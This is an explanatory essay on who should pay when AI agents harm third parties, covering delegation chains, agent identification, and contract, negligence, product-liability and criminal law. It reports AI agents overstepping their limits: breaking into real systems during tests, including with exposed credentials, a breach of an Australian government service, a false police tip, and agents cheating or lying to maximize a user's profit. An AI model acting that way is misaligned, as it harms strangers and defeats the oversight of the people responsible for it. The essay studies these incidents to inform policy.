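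The damage was small. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes "minimal real-world impact" across its cases. The agents involved were developers' internal ones, so these cases can't show how often Muse or Dots harm strangers. They are better evidence of how long detection can take. Two of the best-equipped AI companies took weeks to notice what their own agents had done, and an ordinary user has no security team to search the records.

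### Why it is hard to say who is responsible

Suppose the agent arranging the dinner reserves tables at three restaurants to keep its options open, then fails to cancel two of them. Those two restaurants turn other customers away and lose the evening's income from the tables. At least four parties could have prevented this.

| Party | What it controlled | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The request and the permissions | Asked for one dinner |
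| The developer, which trained the model | How the model tends to behave | Knew nothing about this dinner |
| The deployer, which built the model into a product | Tools, limits and checks | Gave the user a record and a way to cancel |
| The booking website | Deposits and limits on bookings | Couldn't tell that an agent was booking |

Each defence is partly fair, so responsibility is spread across several parties. One party can also have several roles. Meta both develops and deploys Muse. Someone who installs OpenClaw is both its user and its deployer, and relies on a model from one company and free code from volunteers.

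The break-ins during tests had the same problem. An outside partner had built the tests in which Claude entered four real systems. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and the connection was real. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic had trained the model, and the institute had designed the test and opened the connection. The owners of the systems may also share some of the blame. Martin reports that in most of the summer's cases, which involved models from four companies, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

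### Agents that hand work to other agents

Responsibility is spread across more parties when an agent passes part of the job to another company's agent. The dinner agent might request a table from a booking service's agent, which might then use a payment company's agent to take the deposit. The user authorised one table for under $300, but the payment agent may receive only a valid request from the booking agent that doesn't mention the limit.

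Existing technical standards only partly help with this. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, lets an access token list every program that has acted in a chain of delegation. But services are supposed to base access decisions on the user and the program making the current request, and to treat the earlier programs as information only. A service may therefore accept a request even if a program earlier in the chain exceeded its authority. A stricter design would let each agent pass on only a narrower version of the authority it received, so that a $300 limit could be lowered along the chain but never raised or removed.

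Software limits can't capture everything the user meant. Tomašev and colleagues worry that small misunderstandings will be passed down long chains of agents, with each acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". If the first agent leaves out Priya's allergy, the later agents can all follow their instructions perfectly and still book the wrong restaurant. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question requests that are technically allowed but ambiguous. For tasks that can't be undone, they also call for "liability firebreaks", points where the chain stops until someone accepts responsibility for what follows.

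The records are scattered in the same way. The user's agent, the booking agent and the payment agent each have a log, probably on the servers of three companies. No log shows the whole errand, and the restaurant that lost money can't see any of them. To find out where the $300 limit disappeared, someone would have to get the records from all three companies and match them up.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, groups these systems by how much control the participants share. A company that runs every agent in a system can stop them all. In a marketplace with agreed rules, it can stop only its own agents and has to rely on the rules for the others. On the open internet there may be no common rules, and no single organisation can control some of the failures that arise between agents. A personal agent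 that writes to strangers mostly works on the open internet. The report focuses on organisations' agents and doesn't directly analyse consumers' agents dealing with one another, such as two friends' agents settling on a date, where there may be even less oversight.

### Knowing whose agent it is

If an AI agent's bookings leave a restaurant with two empty tables, the restaurant first has to find out who was behind them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on this problem of identification. In February 2026 it launched a programme on standards for AI agents and published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposes a project on how to identify agents, limit what they may do, and keep records that link each action to an agent and to the person or organisation behind it. The proposal mainly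 concerns organisations' own systems, and NIST standards are generally voluntary.

Identification for AI agents works a little like a car's number plate. Without a plate, a person injured in a crash may have nobody to ask, though the plate doesn't show who caused the crash. Identification would also help a restaurant's software notice that one person's agent was holding three tables.

If every agent had to carry its owner's identity, websites could track people more easily. Shops could also use the label to keep agents out, as Amazon wanted to do with Perplexity's Assistant. An agent could instead show a code that only its provider can connect to a name, and the provider could reveal the name after a proper legal request. This would keep most websites from identifying users, but the provider would still know who they are.

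### The law as it stands

No general law on AI agents settles who pays for the harm they cause, so courts apply older rules. Under the law of agency, an agent is a person who acts for someone else. Software doesn't qualify, and American law generally treats it as a tool of whoever uses it. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. If an AI agent books a table and accepts the restaurant's charge for missed bookings, the user would probably have to pay that charge if nobody shows up.

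Mistakes are harder to handle under contract law. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case from 2020, trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault. The exchange's operator cancelled the trades, and the Court of Appeal found that this broke its contract. To judge whether the other side had taken advantage of a mistake, the judges considered what its programmer knew when writing the software. That approach makes sense for a program that follows fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer wrote the rule that produced the price.

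A company usually can't avoid liability by blaming its software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim on the grounds that the AI acted autonomously, but it doesn't specify which of them should pay.

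Someone harmed by an agent usually has to prove negligence if they have no contract with anyone involved. They must show that whoever they are suing owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the damage. It might be careless for a user to let an agent send accusations without reading them, or for a provider to release an agent without testing whether it would send them. But the evidence is mostly in the provider's records, and a provider can argue that it couldn't have foreseen the failure. Courts also often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a restaurant with no cancellation terms might recover nothing for a cancelled booking.

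Product liability is easier on the injured person, who has to show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive includes software and covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. If the agent left out Priya's allergy and she ended up in hospital, she could claim against the provider, even though she never used the agent. She would still have to trace the omission to a defect, but a court can presume a defect if the provider withholds evidence or the technology makes it excessively hard to prove. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help the restaurants. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business, which may include OpenClaw.

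US courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to go ahead, but that was an early ruling about a companion, and it doesn't bind other courts.

The EU AI Act mostly tries to prevent harm and gives victims no right to compensation. Companies that make the most powerful general models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. The Act also puts duties on deployers, but its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who uses an agent to arrange a dinner has almost no duties under the Act, while a company that uses the same agent to screen job applicants has many. Data-protection law gives people separate rights when an agent misuses information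 about them.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Someone harmed by an agent could then sue the developer directly instead of working out which of several companies was careless. The bill is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

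Australia may make it a crime for AI developers not to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government has accepted a recommendation to consider this "failure to prevent" offence. The government also plans a regulator with power to impose significant penalties. Existing hacking laws were written for people who mean to break in, so they are hard to apply when an agent breaks in and its developer wanted a report on medical spending. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Albanese didn't directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

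### The case for making developers pay

Developers and providers can usually prevent harm most cheaply. Suppose one errand in 10,000 costs a stranger $500, and an extra check that costs one cent per errand would prevent it. The average harm is five cents per errand, so a provider that runs 100 million errands would spend $1 million to prevent $5 million of harm. A user who runs 200 errands a year would face an average liability of only $10 a year, which is probably too little to change their habits, and they couldn't install the check themselves. These numbers are invented, but providers do operate at a much larger scale than individual users.

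Providers also see the same failure across many users, can change the product for everyone, and can buy insurance. Users mostly can't inspect a model, and they are poor at catching its mistakes, as Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts showed. A rule that made users pay for everything they had approved would therefore fail to prevent many harms. It could also leave victims without compensation, since a user may have no money.

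The main objection is that a developer often can't know what an action means. An email that accuses someone of theft may be a crime report or a lie, and the model has only the user's version. A developer who had to pay for every lie might make the agent refuse legitimate complaints too. Strict liability would be hardest on people who give software away. A volunteer who wrote part of OpenClaw earns nothing from the tasks strangers give it and has no way to stop them.

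### The case for making users pay

Users choose the task, decide which accounts to connect and benefit from the result. They also know things that the provider doesn't, such as whether the car they are selling was in a crash. The law makes employers pay for most harm that employees do at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong, and people who hand errands to an agent benefit from its work much as employers benefit from their employees' work.

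The cheating experiments strengthen this case. If only developers had to pay for the harm, a user could tell an agent to maximize profit, avoid asking how it did so and keep the money. A user who might have to compensate the buyer of the crashed car would have a reason to tell the agent to disclose the crash. Köbis and colleagues also found that people who could choose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest ones. Developers competing for such customers would have a reason to build agents that ask few questions.

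But the comparison with employers is imperfect, because an employer can train, supervise and dismiss a worker, while most users can do little more than rewrite their instructions or switch to another product. Making a user pay in full for a failure that no instruction would have prevented would be harsh and would do little to make agents safer.

It would be sensible to divide responsibility according to what each side could control. The user would answer for goals that invite cheating and for permissions that were plainly too broad, and the provider would answer for agents that break a clear instruction or force their way past a barrier. The injured person shouldn't have to settle that division before being compensated. When several parties share the blame for one injury, many legal systems already let the victim recover the full amount from any of them, and that party can then claim a share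 from the others. With agents, the victim would usually claim from the provider, which has the money and the records, and the provider could then recover from a user who wanted the harm.

None of these rules helps a victim who never learns of the harm. The police in Philadelphia didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, and Services Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI. A company that expects to pay may have a reason to keep quiet. The Australian review also recommended that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). A deadline that started when the company discovered the incident would have shortened the 29 days OpenAI took to send its email, but not the weeks before its staff found the breach.
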